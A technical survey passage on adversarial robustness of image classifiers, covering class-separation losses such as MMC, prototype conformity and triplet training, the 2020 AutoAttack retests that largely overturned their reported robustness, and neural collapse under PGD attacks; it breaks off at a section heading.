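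"Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness" calculates that under cross-entropy, the density around an image in feature space depends on the number of images that share both its class and its strongest wrong class. For ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, this is fewer than two images on average. Under the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, the density depends on the number of images in the whole class, which is about 1,300.

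The argument has a gap even if the calculation is right. Squeezing the same images into a smaller volume raises the density without adding information about altered images. An attack can also move an image's features outside the dense region, where the density does not indicate how the network behaves.

Their experimental results still looked good. After 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, a 32-layer MMC network kept 24.8% accuracy. A version with centres placed at random on the same sphere kept 18.4%. An older loss by the same group, which uses the same well-spaced centres but keeps softmax, scored 9.7%. The group took this as evidence that the robustness comes mainly from compact classes and that good spacing adds to it. A 110-layer MMC network kept 31.4%.

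### Other ways of placing the centres

*Beyond cross-entropy* (Ali, Migliorati and colleagues, 2020) gives each class a target distribution instead of a single point. Its *Gaussian class-conditional simplex* loss uses a feature space with one coordinate per class. It trains the features of class $k$ to follow a normal distribution centred at 70 on the $k$th axis, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Any two centres are about 99 apart.

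The loss works on batches rather than single images. For each class, it compares the mean $m_k$ and covariance $S_k$ of the features in the batch with the target mean $t_k$ and covariance $T$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With $K$ classes, the term for class $k$ is

$$\log\frac{|T|}{|S_k|} - K + \mathrm{tr}(T^{-1}S_k) + (t_k - m_k)^\top T^{-1}(t_k - m_k).$$

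The last part grows when the batch's centre is wrong, and the rest when its spread is wrong. A small batch contains little information about the tails of a distribution, so Ali and colleagues add a penalty on kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. The predicted class is the one with the largest coordinate.

On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, a large network trained this way reached 96.19% accuracy, slightly above the 95.78% for cross-entropy. Ali and colleagues also claim better robustness than several competing methods under three attacks. They argue that equal spacing leaves no short path into a neighbouring class, so an attack has to be much stronger. That holds for paths in feature space, but an attack only has to be small in pixel space.

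Two further designs follow a similar plan. An *orthogonal classifier* fixes the weight vectors of the last layer at right angles to each other. The *repulsive prototypes* method spreads class centres far apart, then trains the network to map images onto them. The two independent retests from 2020, by Croce and Hein and by Tramèr and colleagues, did not include these designs or the Gaussian simplex loss. Those retests went so badly for the two most closely related designs that it seems wise to treat any robustness figures for the other three as upper bounds until someone has attacked them independently.

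### The retests of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on public copies of the 110-layer prototype conformity and MMC networks, using the whole CIFAR-10 test set and a budget of 8/255. Their results for an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues make a useful comparison. All the figures are accuracies in per cent:

| | Prototype conformity | MMC | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
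| Unaltered images | 89.16 | 93.52 | 87.14 |
| Under attack, as first reported | 32.32 | 31.4 | 47.04 |
| PGD with cross-entropy loss | 8.16 | 89.48 | 44.75 |
| PGD with scale-free loss | 1.13 | 0.00 | 44.28 |
| FAB | 0.71 | 0.00 | 44.75 |
| Square Attack | 33.91 | 35.82 | 53.10 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 0.28 | 0.00 | 44.04 |

(The origin of the 32.32% is unclear. Mustafa and colleagues' paper gives 27.2% under PGD, and Mustafa and colleagues' code page gives 31.10%. The choice hardly matters next to 0.28%.)

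Tramèr and colleagues independently attacked MMC with their own method and reduced its accuracy to below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031. Two groups using different attacks therefore found that MMC had essentially no robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network lost only three percentage points under the same testing.

On the adversarially trained network, accuracy under the three gradient-based attacks varies by no more than half a point. On MMC, it ranges from 89.48% to zero, and a range that wide is a warning sign. Anyone who had run only the cross-entropy attack would have concluded that MMC was by far the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier of its time.

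### Why the cross-entropy attack failed on MMC

Tramèr and colleagues found the logits of an MMC network very abnormal, with the largest usually near 0 and the rest near $-200$. The geometry of the centres explains this if the logits are negative squared distances. When an image's features lie on the correct centre, the squared distance is 0 to that centre and about 222 to each of the others.

Softmax turns a gap of 200 into a probability of $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$, for each wrong class. Networks normally use single-precision arithmetic, which can't represent a number that small, so the computer stores zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then vanishes, as it does for any extremely confident network. This is why the network kept 89.48% accuracy under the attack, compared with 93.52% on unaltered images.

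The other PGD attack in AutoAttack avoids this with its scale-free loss. In its simplest form, Croce and Hein define it as

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Rescaling the logits changes the top and the bottom of the fraction equally, and there are no exponentials to round to zero. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, and with it the accuracy fell from 89.48% to 0.00%. The network was the same in both attacks, and so was the step-size rule.

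The Gaussian simplex loss may carry a similar risk. Its target coordinates are 70 for the correct class and 0 for the others. An attack that applies softmax to these values starts with a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-31}$ for each wrong class, which is close to the limit of single precision.

### Why the original MMC attacks failed too

Vanishing gradients are only a partial explanation, because they don't account for the 31.4% that Pang and colleagues reported. Pang and colleagues realised that a cross-entropy attack is poorly suited to MMC networks, so they attacked the MMC loss itself. That loss is a squared distance that doesn't go through softmax, so its gradient doesn't vanish in the same way. Attacks of 100 and 200 steps gave much the same accuracy as 50 steps. Tramèr and colleagues write that the MMC paper had no adaptive attacks, which doesn't match the published version. They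 may have worked from an earlier one.

The attack's objective is a more likely explanation. Pang and colleagues' main attack moves the features as far as possible from the correct class's centre, but this doesn't necessarily bring them closer to another centre. Suppose the features start at $\mu_y$, 10 from the origin, and the attack moves them straight outwards to $3\mu_y$. They have moved 20, which is more than the distance between two centres. The attack has greatly increased its loss, but the correct centre is still the nearest one, so the prediction hasn't changed.

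Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, meaning that even a perfect optimiser could maximise it without fooling the classifier. Their attack on MMC minimised $\|\phi(x') - \mu_i\|^2$ for each wrong class $i$ in turn, and counted as a success if any of the nine attempts worked. Pang and colleagues had also tried pulling the features towards a chosen wrong centre, which left the 110-layer network with 34.4% accuracy. That attack apparently targeted only one wrong class per image, which may not have been the easiest to reach.

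Two other results fit this explanation. Croce and Hein tried the scale-free loss without choosing target classes, and it reduced accuracy to 0.49%. That loss compares the correct class with its strongest rival, so maximizing it tends to move features toward another class. Tramèr and colleagues found that dividing the MMC logits by a large constant, the standard fix for vanishing gradients, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18% by itself. However, no one has isolated the cause with a controlled comparison, and the number of restarts and the step sizes may also have contributed.

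Pang and colleagues had checked for gradient masking, but with a kind of test that can easily miss a bad loss. They ran SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient by evaluating the loss at many random points near the image. With 128 samples per step, a 32-layer MMC network kept 57.0% accuracy. This fell to 41.0% with 4,096 samples and to 37.0% with 8,192, close to the 36.0% under ten steps of PGD. They concluded that the robustness was genuine. But SPSA optimised the same loss as PGD, so the agreement suggests that the gradients of that loss were accurate but does not show whether following them would lead to another class.

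### Why the attacks on prototype conformity stopped short

The cross-entropy attack reduced the accuracy of prototype conformity to 8.16%. The original attack had used the same loss but left accuracy at about 30%, so the main difference must be in how the two attacks searched for adversarial examples.

Mustafa and colleagues used ten steps of PGD, each of size $\epsilon/10$, so a pixel value could move by at most $\epsilon$ in total. PGD starts at a random point within $\epsilon$ of the original value, a range $2\epsilon$ wide. A value that starts near one end of the range therefore can't reach the other, even if the attack would be stronger there. Croce and Hein's version takes 100 steps, starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$ and halves it when progress stalls.

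Tramèr and colleagues found the same ten-step setting in an unrelated defence, an ensemble of networks trained to make diverse predictions. Tripling the step size reduced its accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and to 250, 10%. So much of a defence's reported robustness can come solely from testing it with too short an attack.

Mustafa and colleagues did look for gradient masking, and they ran the checks that the literature of the time recommended:

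- Attacks with many steps should succeed more often than attacks with one. A one-step attack left 67.7% accuracy and ten-step PGD left 27.2%.
- Attackers who can see inside the network should do better than those who can't. Adversarial examples made on a different network left 76.4% accuracy or more.
- Accuracy should keep falling as the budget grows, and eventually reach zero. It did.

They also ran PGD with the sum of cross-entropy and the prototype conformity loss as its objective, using the learned centres. This lowered accuracy under PGD only from 27.2% to 27.09%.

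These checks are sensible, but a network with almost no robust accuracy can pass all of them. They compare attacks with one another, and the attacks can rank in the expected order even if the strongest one stops too early. Even Square Attack wouldn't have revealed the problem, since it left 33.91% accuracy, more than the 27.2% left by the original PGD attack. On MMC, the same comparison would have shown that the cross-entropy attack was too weak, because it left 89.48% while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 35.82%.

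Together, the two papers show why evaluators have to vary both the attack's loss and its search. Pang and colleagues lengthened their attack to 200 steps but kept losses that were poor at directing it toward another class. Mustafa and colleagues tried more than one loss, but the PGD attack in their main results had only ten steps.

### What the retests leave standing

The researchers who proposed these losses don't appear to have disputed the attacks at the time. Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences they had broken, including MMC. One team, which they don't name, didn't reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked. In the journal version of their paper on prototype conformity, Mustafa and colleagues repeat that their method does not suffer from gradient masking, and they present the attack on the combined loss as one of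 the new additions. That attack was hardly stronger than the original one, as the figures above show.

Tramèr and colleagues aimed to test the original evaluations. They allow that some version of these techniques might improve robustness, provided that tests with a strong adaptive attack support the claim. The retests cover particular trained networks at particular budgets, so they can't rule out that a better separation loss could work.

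There is some evidence of a small real gain. Pang and colleagues also ran an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change, measured as a straight-line distance, that fools the network. They used a more suitable loss for this attack, the difference between the squared distances to the nearest wrong centre and to the right one. The average change needed to fool the network was 0.07 with cross-entropy training, 0.17 with MMC, and between 0.63 and 0.68 with adversarial training using ordinary cross-entropy.

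Attacks give only upper bounds on the average change needed, so a stronger search might shrink the gap between 0.07 and 0.17. If these averages are accurate, MMC more than doubled the change needed, though from a very low starting point. That would still be compatible with 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255, which allows a straight-line change of up to 1.74. Under random noise, the MMC network kept 69.3% accuracy and the cross-entropy network kept 52.0%, but random noise is a far weaker test than a chosen perturbation.

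## Class separation combined with adversarial training

A separation loss applied only to unaltered images doesn't limit how far an attack can move their features. Adversarial training already produces attacked images at every step, and applying the separation loss to those images too makes it act directly on that movement.

Suppose the class centres are at least $D$ apart, and let $\rho$ be the greatest distance between an image's features and the correct centre under any permitted attack. A nearest-centre classifier classifies the image correctly under every such attack if $\rho < D/2$. Clustering unaltered images guarantees only that $\rho \le r + L\epsilon$, where $r$ is their spread and $L$ is unconstrained. With $D = 10$, $r = 1$ and $L = 400$, as in the last row of the earlier table, the bound at $\epsilon = 8/255$ is about 13.5, which is too large to guarantee correct classification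 because $D/2$ is 5. Training that pulls the features of attacked images towards their class centre can reduce $\rho$ directly, without requiring a value for $L$.

Training uses only the attacked versions of training images that PGD finds, and the worst of these gives only a lower bound on $\rho$. If PGD fails to find the most damaging changes, the separation loss does not account for them.

A separation loss can also add less to adversarial training than to standard training. Adversarial training lowers the cross-entropy of attacked images, so it already penalises features that an attack has moved towards another class.

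### Triplet loss adversarial training

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, built such a term from triplets of images. Their plots had suggested that attacked images land among images of the wrong class, even after adversarial training. For each training image, they do the following:

1. They run PGD on the image, say a cat, to raise its cross-entropy loss. The altered cat is the *anchor*, $x'_a$.
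2. They pick another cat at random and leave it unaltered. This is the *positive*, $x_p$.
3. They take a batch of unaltered images and find the one from another class whose features are closest to the anchor's. This is the *negative*, $x_n$.
4. They adjust the network so that the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least a margin $\alpha$.

The loss for the last step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trip}} = \big[d(x'_a, x_p) - d(x'_a, x_n) + \alpha\big]_+,$$

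where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The distance $d$ depends only on the angle between the two feature vectors:

$$d(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \frac{|\phi(x_1)\cdot\phi(x_2)|}{\|\phi(x_1)\|\,\|\phi(x_2)\|}.$$

With a hypothetical margin of 0.2, if the altered cat is 0.30 from the other cat and 0.35 from the nearest dog, the loss is 0.15. Once the dog is at least 0.50 away, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect. Unlike the prototype conformity loss, this loss has a minimum, and the network can't lower it by making all its features longer.

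The full training loss is the cross-entropy of the anchor, plus $\lambda_1$ times the triplet loss, plus a penalty on the lengths of the three feature vectors. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training with Triplet Loss*, also from 2019, describes a similar method that applies a triplet loss to the output of the last layer. Mao and colleagues chose the layer before it because that layer has more dimensions and so tends to preserve more information.

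The PGD attack in step 1 does not include the triplet loss. In the published paper, Mao and colleagues give inefficiency as the reason, but in an earlier preprint they wrote that including the term stopped training from converging, which is a more serious problem.

### Choosing the negative

Most images from other classes make poor negatives. A random ship is probably already far from the altered cat, so the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from the triplet. The closest image in the whole training set would be more informative, but finding it takes too long and very hard negatives can slow convergence, so the search covers only one batch.

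Mao and colleagues tested the choice of nearby negatives by training a network with random ones instead. Under PGD with 20 random restarts, this network kept 45.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.03% for the full method and 45.21% for plain adversarial training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 81.02%, five points lower than the full method's. Since the random version has the same pull towards the right class and the same length penalty, these results suggest that the nearby negatives produce most of the gain.

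The evidence is less clear-cut with a single PGD start. The random version then has 49.94% accuracy, which is close to the full method's 51.59% and well above the 45.72% for plain adversarial training. Restarts therefore lower the random version's accuracy by more than four points and that of the other two networks by less than two, and it isn't clear why.

The search slows training but not the finished classifier. One training step takes 1.80 seconds with a single random negative, 2.26 seconds with a batch of 250 candidates, 3.62 seconds with 1,000 and 5.99 seconds with 2,000. Mao and colleagues say that robustness peaks at batches of 500 to 1,000, but accuracy under single-start PGD varies only between 50.20% and 51.22% for all batches from 250 to 2,000, with no steady trend.

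Swapping the roles of the two cat images, so that the unaltered one is the anchor, lowered accuracy under an attack with 20 restarts from 50.03% to 49.15%. After the swap, the attacked image appears only in the loss term that pulls images together, and the term that pushes images apart acts on the unaltered cat image.

### What AutoAttack leaves of the gain

Croce and Hein included the triplet network in their 2020 tests, along with an adversarially trained version of MMC, the loss with fixed class centres. The figures are accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

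| | Plain adversarial training | Triplet loss | MMC with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.14 | 86.21 | 80.89 |
| Under attack, as first reported | 47.04 | 50.03 | 55.0 |
| PGD with cross-entropy loss | 44.75 | 49.65 | 57.07 |
| AutoAttack | 44.04 | 47.41 | 43.48 |

Comparisons across papers are risky because the networks and training recipes differ, but the first two columns are probably comparable. Mao and colleagues used the same architecture and settings as Mądry and colleagues, and their baseline has the same accuracy on unaltered images, 87.14%, as the network that Croce and Hein tested. If the baseline is that network, the triplet method gains 3.37 points under AutoAttack, compared with 4.82 in the original tests.

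*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 46.95% under AutoAttack for an 18-layer network trained three times with ten-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points. If the networks in the table vary about as much, chance is unlikely to explain the 3.37-point gap, but it could easily explain the half-point gap between MMC and plain adversarial training.

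The same result also shows how much the training recipe matters. The 18-layer network was trained without a separation term, yet it beats the wide network of Mądry and colleagues by almost as much as the triplet network does.

The gain is smaller elsewhere. On a plain convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the triplet loss raised accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 34.83% to 35.38%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy under 20 restarts rose from 19.25% to 20.47%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 44.77% to 40.89%.

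Mao and colleagues also checked whether the features moved as intended. They took the attacked images that still fooled the network and divided their average distance from images of the wrong class by the average distance among those images themselves. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ratio was 1.053 with plain adversarial training and 1.093 with the triplet loss. On Tiny ImageNet it fell slightly, from 0.9949 to 0.9937, even though robust accuracy rose. This is weak support for the idea that extra separation produced the extra robustness. (The ratio does leave out the attacked images that the triplet network gets right, and these may have moved the most.)

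### How an added defence can weaken adversarial training

In the original figures, the adversarially trained MMC network appeared eight points better than plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it does slightly worse, and it is also six points less accurate on unaltered images. Its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack is 57.07%, more than 13 points higher than under AutoAttack, while the gap for plain adversarial training is 0.71 points. Adversarial training gave the MMC network real robustness, which the version without it lacked, but the cross-entropy attack still badly overestimates that robustness.

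Many defences combined with adversarial training are less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the attack used during training. If the added defence makes the gradients useless, PGD produces changes to the input that do little damage. The network learns to resist those changes and its training loss is low, but a stronger attack can later find the harmful changes that training missed.

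One of their examples is *k-winners-take-all*, a defence that keeps only the $k$ largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the outputs change abruptly and the gradient is little help in choosing an attack's next step. Adding PGD training to such a network doesn't fix this, because the training attack depends on the same gradients.

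Tramèr and colleagues list this problem for three of the thirteen defences they studied. MMC isn't one of the three, since they attacked only the version without adversarial training. The explanation would fit the MMC figures if MMC's training attack had a weakness like that of the cross-entropy attack. But the difference from plain adversarial training is too small, and the training recipes are too different, to conclude that the MMC loss did any harm.

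Separation losses seem prone to the problem, because widening the gaps between classes can also shrink the gradients that PGD uses. The triplet network shows only a mild version of it, with 49.65% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 47.41% under AutoAttack.

### Local and global compactness

The triplet loss pulls an attacked image towards a random member of its class. Bui, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*, also pull it towards its own unaltered version. Their *local compactness* term is the average of

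$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|$$

over images $x$ and their attacked versions $x'$. This is close to a direct penalty on how far an attack moves the features.

They worried that this term alone might let the features of each class spread out, so they added a *global compactness* term. It sums the feature distances between pairs of images in a batch, with a weight of 1 for pairs from the same class and about $-0.01$ for pairs from different classes. With ten equally common classes, nine pairs in ten come from different classes, but the total weight pulling same-class features together is still about eleven times the total weight pushing different classes apart.

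A network can halve the local term without changing any of its decisions, by halving all the features and doubling the weights of the last layer. Pushing the classes apart counteracts this, but only weakly.

Bui and colleagues also add terms that keep the decision boundary in the gaps between clusters. One of these terms rewards confident predictions on both unaltered and attacked images. Very high confidence makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish, so this method particularly needs to be tested with an attack that does not rely on that loss. They report improvements over plain adversarial training and TRADES, but they tested with PGD, using 20 steps on CIFAR-10. Given what happened to the PGD figures for MMC, it is hard to know how much of the improvement would remain under AutoAttack.

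### Adversarial feature alignment and contrastive losses

A *supervised contrastive loss* compares each image with a whole batch instead of with one positive and one negative. Park and colleagues adapted it to attacked images in their method, adversarial feature alignment. Let $A$ be a batch of unaltered images and $P$ the images in it that share the class of the attacked image $x'$. The loss for $x'$ is

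$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\log\frac{e^{u(x')\cdot u(p)/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A}e^{u(x')\cdot u(a)/\tau}}.$$

Here $u$ is the output, scaled to length 1, of a small extra network that takes the features as input, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls when $x'$ moves towards its own class and away from the others. The exponentials give the most weight to the closest images from other classes, so there is no need to search for a hard negative.

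Park and colleagues also use this loss for the training attack. PGD changes each image to push its features away from its own class and towards the others, and the network then learns to undo that movement. A second term clusters the unaltered images. Once the feature map is trained, Park and colleagues freeze it and train only the last layer, again on attacked images.

In their comparison, robustness depended on which images the loss clustered. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network trained with the contrastive loss on unaltered images alone had 0.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.05% for adversarial feature alignment. Yet the smallest distance between unaltered test images and training images of another class was almost the same in the two feature spaces, at 3.547 and 3.674 respectively. When PGD altered the test images, that distance fell to 1.447 in the first network but only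 to 3.260 in the second.

Even so, that distance doesn't predict robustness reliably. Plain adversarial training scored 1.480 on attacked images, hardly better than the 1.447, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.15%. The distance is a minimum over thousands of images, so it depends on a few extreme cases.

The 38.15% baseline is itself a problem, because it is low and the method's apparent gain of 14 points is measured against it. The 18-layer network in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reached 46.95% with plain PGD training. Against that baseline, the gain would be about five points. Park and colleagues' baseline also lost 11 points between their PGD test and AutoAttack, an unusually large drop for plain adversarial training.

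Park and colleagues also tried two simpler ways to use a contrastive loss. Adding one to adversarial training, with the attack aimed only at cross-entropy, gave 41.42% accuracy under PGD, compared with 49.18% for adversarial training alone. Using the ordinary contrastive loss on attacked images, without unaltered images as reference points, gave 43.04%. Their full method reached 57.77%. Park and colleagues implemented the rival methods themselves and may have tuned them less carefully than their own, but the results show that adding class separation to adversarial training can reduce accuracy under attack.

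Park and colleagues argue that their network also resists an adaptive attack. PGD on the contrastive loss fooled the network on 28.99% of images, compared with 42.23% for standard PGD. The lower rate shows that the contrastive loss is a poor guide for an attacker, so it isn't evidence of robustness. The result is also slightly worrying, because training relied on the same loss to find adversarial examples.

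### What the leading CIFAR-10 classifiers use

In Bunzel's comparison of CIFAR-10 models up to 2024, the highest robust accuracy is 75.28%, achieved by Amini and colleagues' MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, a very large network. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%. Its robust accuracy is 31 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, and this difference is more than nine times the gain from the triplet loss.

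Much of the progress came from more training data. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces part of the RobustBench table. It lists an 18-layer network that reached 58.63% accuracy under AutoAttack using 100 million synthetic images. That is almost 12 points more than the 46.95% for plain PGD training of a similar network, although the extra images may not explain the whole difference.

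Park and colleagues describe a training method by Wang and colleagues that once led RobustBench. It adds images generated by a diffusion model to the CIFAR-10 training images and labels the generated ones with an ordinary classifier. The training loss is TRADES, with no separation term. With a million generated images, a network of 36 million parameters reached 63.07% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Wang and colleagues scored higher with a network of 267 million.

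Without such recipes, networks that rely on changes to the features alone are much less robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares several add-ons for adversarially trained networks. With two recent ones, a wide 34-layer network had roughly 50% accuracy under the strongest tests. The paper's own method, which amplifies some activations and weakens others, improved an 18-layer network by 4.99% against a combination of attacks. Methods other than triplet losses can therefore produce gains of the size that Mao and colleagues found.

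The most informative test of a separation term adds it to a strong training recipe. Park and colleagues added adversarial feature alignment to Wang and colleagues' method, keeping the network, number of generated images, batch size and training length the same. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 90.91% to 91.79%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 63.07% to 62.94%. Doubling the batch size and training length of the original recipe, without the separation term, changed accuracy under AutoAttack more, to 62.39%. Park and colleagues lacked the computing resources to try more generated images or a larger network, so the term could still help in those settings.

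## Neural collapse: near-perfect clusters under attack

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that ordinary cross-entropy training produces tight clusters without a separation loss if it continues long after the network has learned to classify its training images correctly. They called this *neural collapse*. It is a good test of the claim that separation alone gives robustness, because the clusters are almost perfect and there is no unusual loss to interfere with an attack.

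### The four properties

Papyan and colleagues use the term *terminal phase* for the part of training after the training error has reached zero, when the loss is still falling. They trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets and tracked the features of the training images.

Let $\mu_k$ be the mean of the features of class $k$ and $\mu_G$ the mean over all classes. Let $\tilde\mu_k$ be the direction from $\mu_G$ to $\mu_k$, scaled to length 1. With $C$ classes, neural collapse means that:

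- The within-class spread vanishes, so $\phi(x) \to \mu_k$ for every training image $x$ of class $k$.
- The class centres end up at the same distance $\|\mu_k - \mu_G\|$ from the overall mean and at equal angles to each other, with $\tilde\mu_j \cdot \tilde\mu_k \to -\frac{1}{C-1}$ for any two classes.
- The weights of the last layer line up with the centres, so $w_k/\|w_k\| \to \tilde\mu_k$.
- The network's decision comes to match a nearest-centre rule: the class with the largest $w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$ is also the class with the smallest $\|\phi(x) - \mu_k\|$.

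No set of $C$ directions at equal angles can be further apart than this. If $C$ unit vectors all have pairwise cosine $c$, the squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)c$. This can't be negative, so $c$ can't be lower than $-1/(C-1)$. For ten classes the cosine is $-1/9$, or an angle of about 96.4 degrees. Pang and colleagues fixed this arrangement in advance for their MMC loss, and ordinary training gets close to it without fixing it.

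The nearest-centre rule puts the boundary between two classes halfway between their centres. A proponent of the cluster hypothesis could hardly ask for more.

### Why Papyan and colleagues expected robustness

Their argument comes from the theory of linear equations. Suppose $y = Mx$ and one wants to recover $x$ from a slightly wrong $y$. If the matrix $M$ stretches some directions much more than others, a small error in $y$ can become a large error in $x$. The *singular values* of $M$ measure the stretching, and if all the nonzero ones are equal, no direction is especially sensitive to error. The matrix of collapsed class centres has this property. Other researchers had already made networks more robust by forcing the weight matrices towards it, so Papyan and colleagues expected collapse to bring some of the same benefit without such forcing.

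They also prove that, for class centres of limited length, this arrangement gives the lowest error when a little random noise hits the features.

Both arguments start in feature space and ignore how much $\phi$ amplifies a change to the pixels. Papyan and colleagues describe the benefit as an implicit form of stability "in the last-layer", which is a much weaker claim than that the whole network is robust.

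They did run an experiment, using DeepFool on 100 test images per network and dividing the size of each successful change by the norm of the image. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, this figure rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452. The mean is almost ten times the median, so a few networks probably account for most of the average gain. DeepFool may also have overstated the gain, as it may have for Sbailò and Ghiringhelli's networks. We also can't work out a network's robust accuracy at any particular budget from a rise in the average change needed to fool it.

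### Attacking a collapsed network

Su, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023). They trained two standard convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Each network made 400 passes through the data, well into the terminal phase, and every experiment used three independent training runs. They attacked the *training* images, whose features had collapsed, using ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255.

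For comparison, Su and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to every pixel value. Such noise typically has about the same straight-line length as the largest change the attack may make. The noise barely disturbed the clusters. They left the noise measurements out of their plots because these were so close to the measurements for unaltered images.

PGD fooled the ordinarily trained networks on every training image. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true class, the features no longer gathered around class centres, and the group means lost their regular arrangement. Smaller budgets, down to 2/255, disturbed the clusters less. A weak attack would make the networks look more robust than they are, so PGD's strength is not a concern here.

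Near-perfect clusters can therefore coexist with no robustness at all, even on the very images that form the clusters. One can also work out how much stretching this takes. Let $R$ be the distance from the overall mean to each of ten collapsed centres. The centres are then about $1.49R$ apart, and a collapsed image has a feature margin of about $0.745R$. An attack that crosses this margin by changing no pixel value by more than 8/255 must have moved the features by at least

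$$\frac{0.745R}{8/255} \approx 24R$$

per unit of pixel change. The attack succeeded everywhere, so $\phi$ stretches at least this much around every training image. Neural collapse fixes the shape of the clusters but puts no ceiling on the stretching.

Adding such a ceiling during training does not always improve robustness, though. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), it made two classifiers, one with a linear last layer and one with a support vector machine, more robust on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

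### Cluster leaping

PGD raises the loss on the correct class, so it only has to move the features away from the correct centre, and they could end up in the empty space between the clusters. To test this, Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by the class the network now predicted and compared the mean of each group with the centre of that class on unaltered images.

On CIFAR-10, the two directions were within roughly 0.2 radians (11 degrees) of each other, while the centres of different classes are 1.68 radians apart. Su and colleagues call this *cluster leaping*, because the features jump from one class's cluster to the neighbourhood of another's. The match isn't perfect, because the means of the attacked groups differ in length and some lie nearer to the overall mean than others.

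The cross-entropy gradient may explain this. Once a wrong class $j$ has almost all the probability, the gradient is close to $\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y$, and every further step raises the logit of class $j$ and lowers that of the correct class. In a collapsed network, $w_j$ points towards the centre of class $j$, so raising the logit moves the features further in that direction.

An untargeted attack can send most images to a few classes and hardly any to others, which makes the measurements of collapse hard to interpret. Su and colleagues therefore also ran a targeted attack that pushed each class towards the next one, and the last towards the first. It succeeded on every image. The means of the attacked groups again had equal angles between them and lined up with the weights of their target classes, but their lengths still differed and the features within each group stayed more spread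 out. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100.

Mustafa and colleagues' argument required the features that an attacker can reach from one class to stay apart from those reachable from other classes. In these networks, an attacker can alter a cat image so that its features land near another class's centre. A plot of unaltered images can't show this, because it includes only the features' positions before the attack.

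### Adversarial training and TRADES

Su and colleagues then trained the same kinds of network adversarially, until the networks classified every attacked training image correctly. These networks also showed neural collapse, with clusters forming for both the unaltered and the attacked images. The two sets of class centres converged to the same directions, though the attacked images were somewhat more spread out within each class. A nearest-centre rule on these features also withstood the attacks made against the network.

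So an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one can both have nearly perfect clusters on unaltered training images, even though accuracy on attacked training images is 0% for the ordinary network and 100% for the adversarially trained one. The two networks differ only in the position of the attacked images.

The distance between the class centres may shrink as robustness grows. Cao, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Prevalence of simplex compression in adversarial deep neural networks*, found that adversarial training shrinks the whole arrangement of centres, and that it shrinks further as the perturbation budget in training increases. Size alone means little, but if robustness came from pushing the classes apart, one would expect the arrangement to grow.

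TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that Yang and colleagues also measured, complicates the picture further. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x), f(x')\big),$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the network's class probabilities and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities. PGD chooses the altered image $x'$ to make the divergence as large as possible. The constant $\beta$, which Su and colleagues set to 6, weighs the divergence against the ordinary loss on unaltered images.

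Both terms of the TRADES loss approached zero in their experiments, but the networks didn't show neural collapse. The within-class spread, relative to the spread between classes, was about ten times larger than with adversarial training, on both unaltered and attacked images. The class centres didn't settle into the regular arrangement either. Yet TRADES is at least as good a defence, since it beat plain adversarial training under PGD in Yang and colleagues' tests.

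Collapse is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. But ten times a very small spread can still be small, so TRADES shows only that a network can be robust without near-perfect clusters, not that it can be robust without any separation. A network that classifies all its training images correctly must still have planes separating the classes in feature space. Su and colleagues don't explain why the two methods differ.

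### Collapse is weaker on test images

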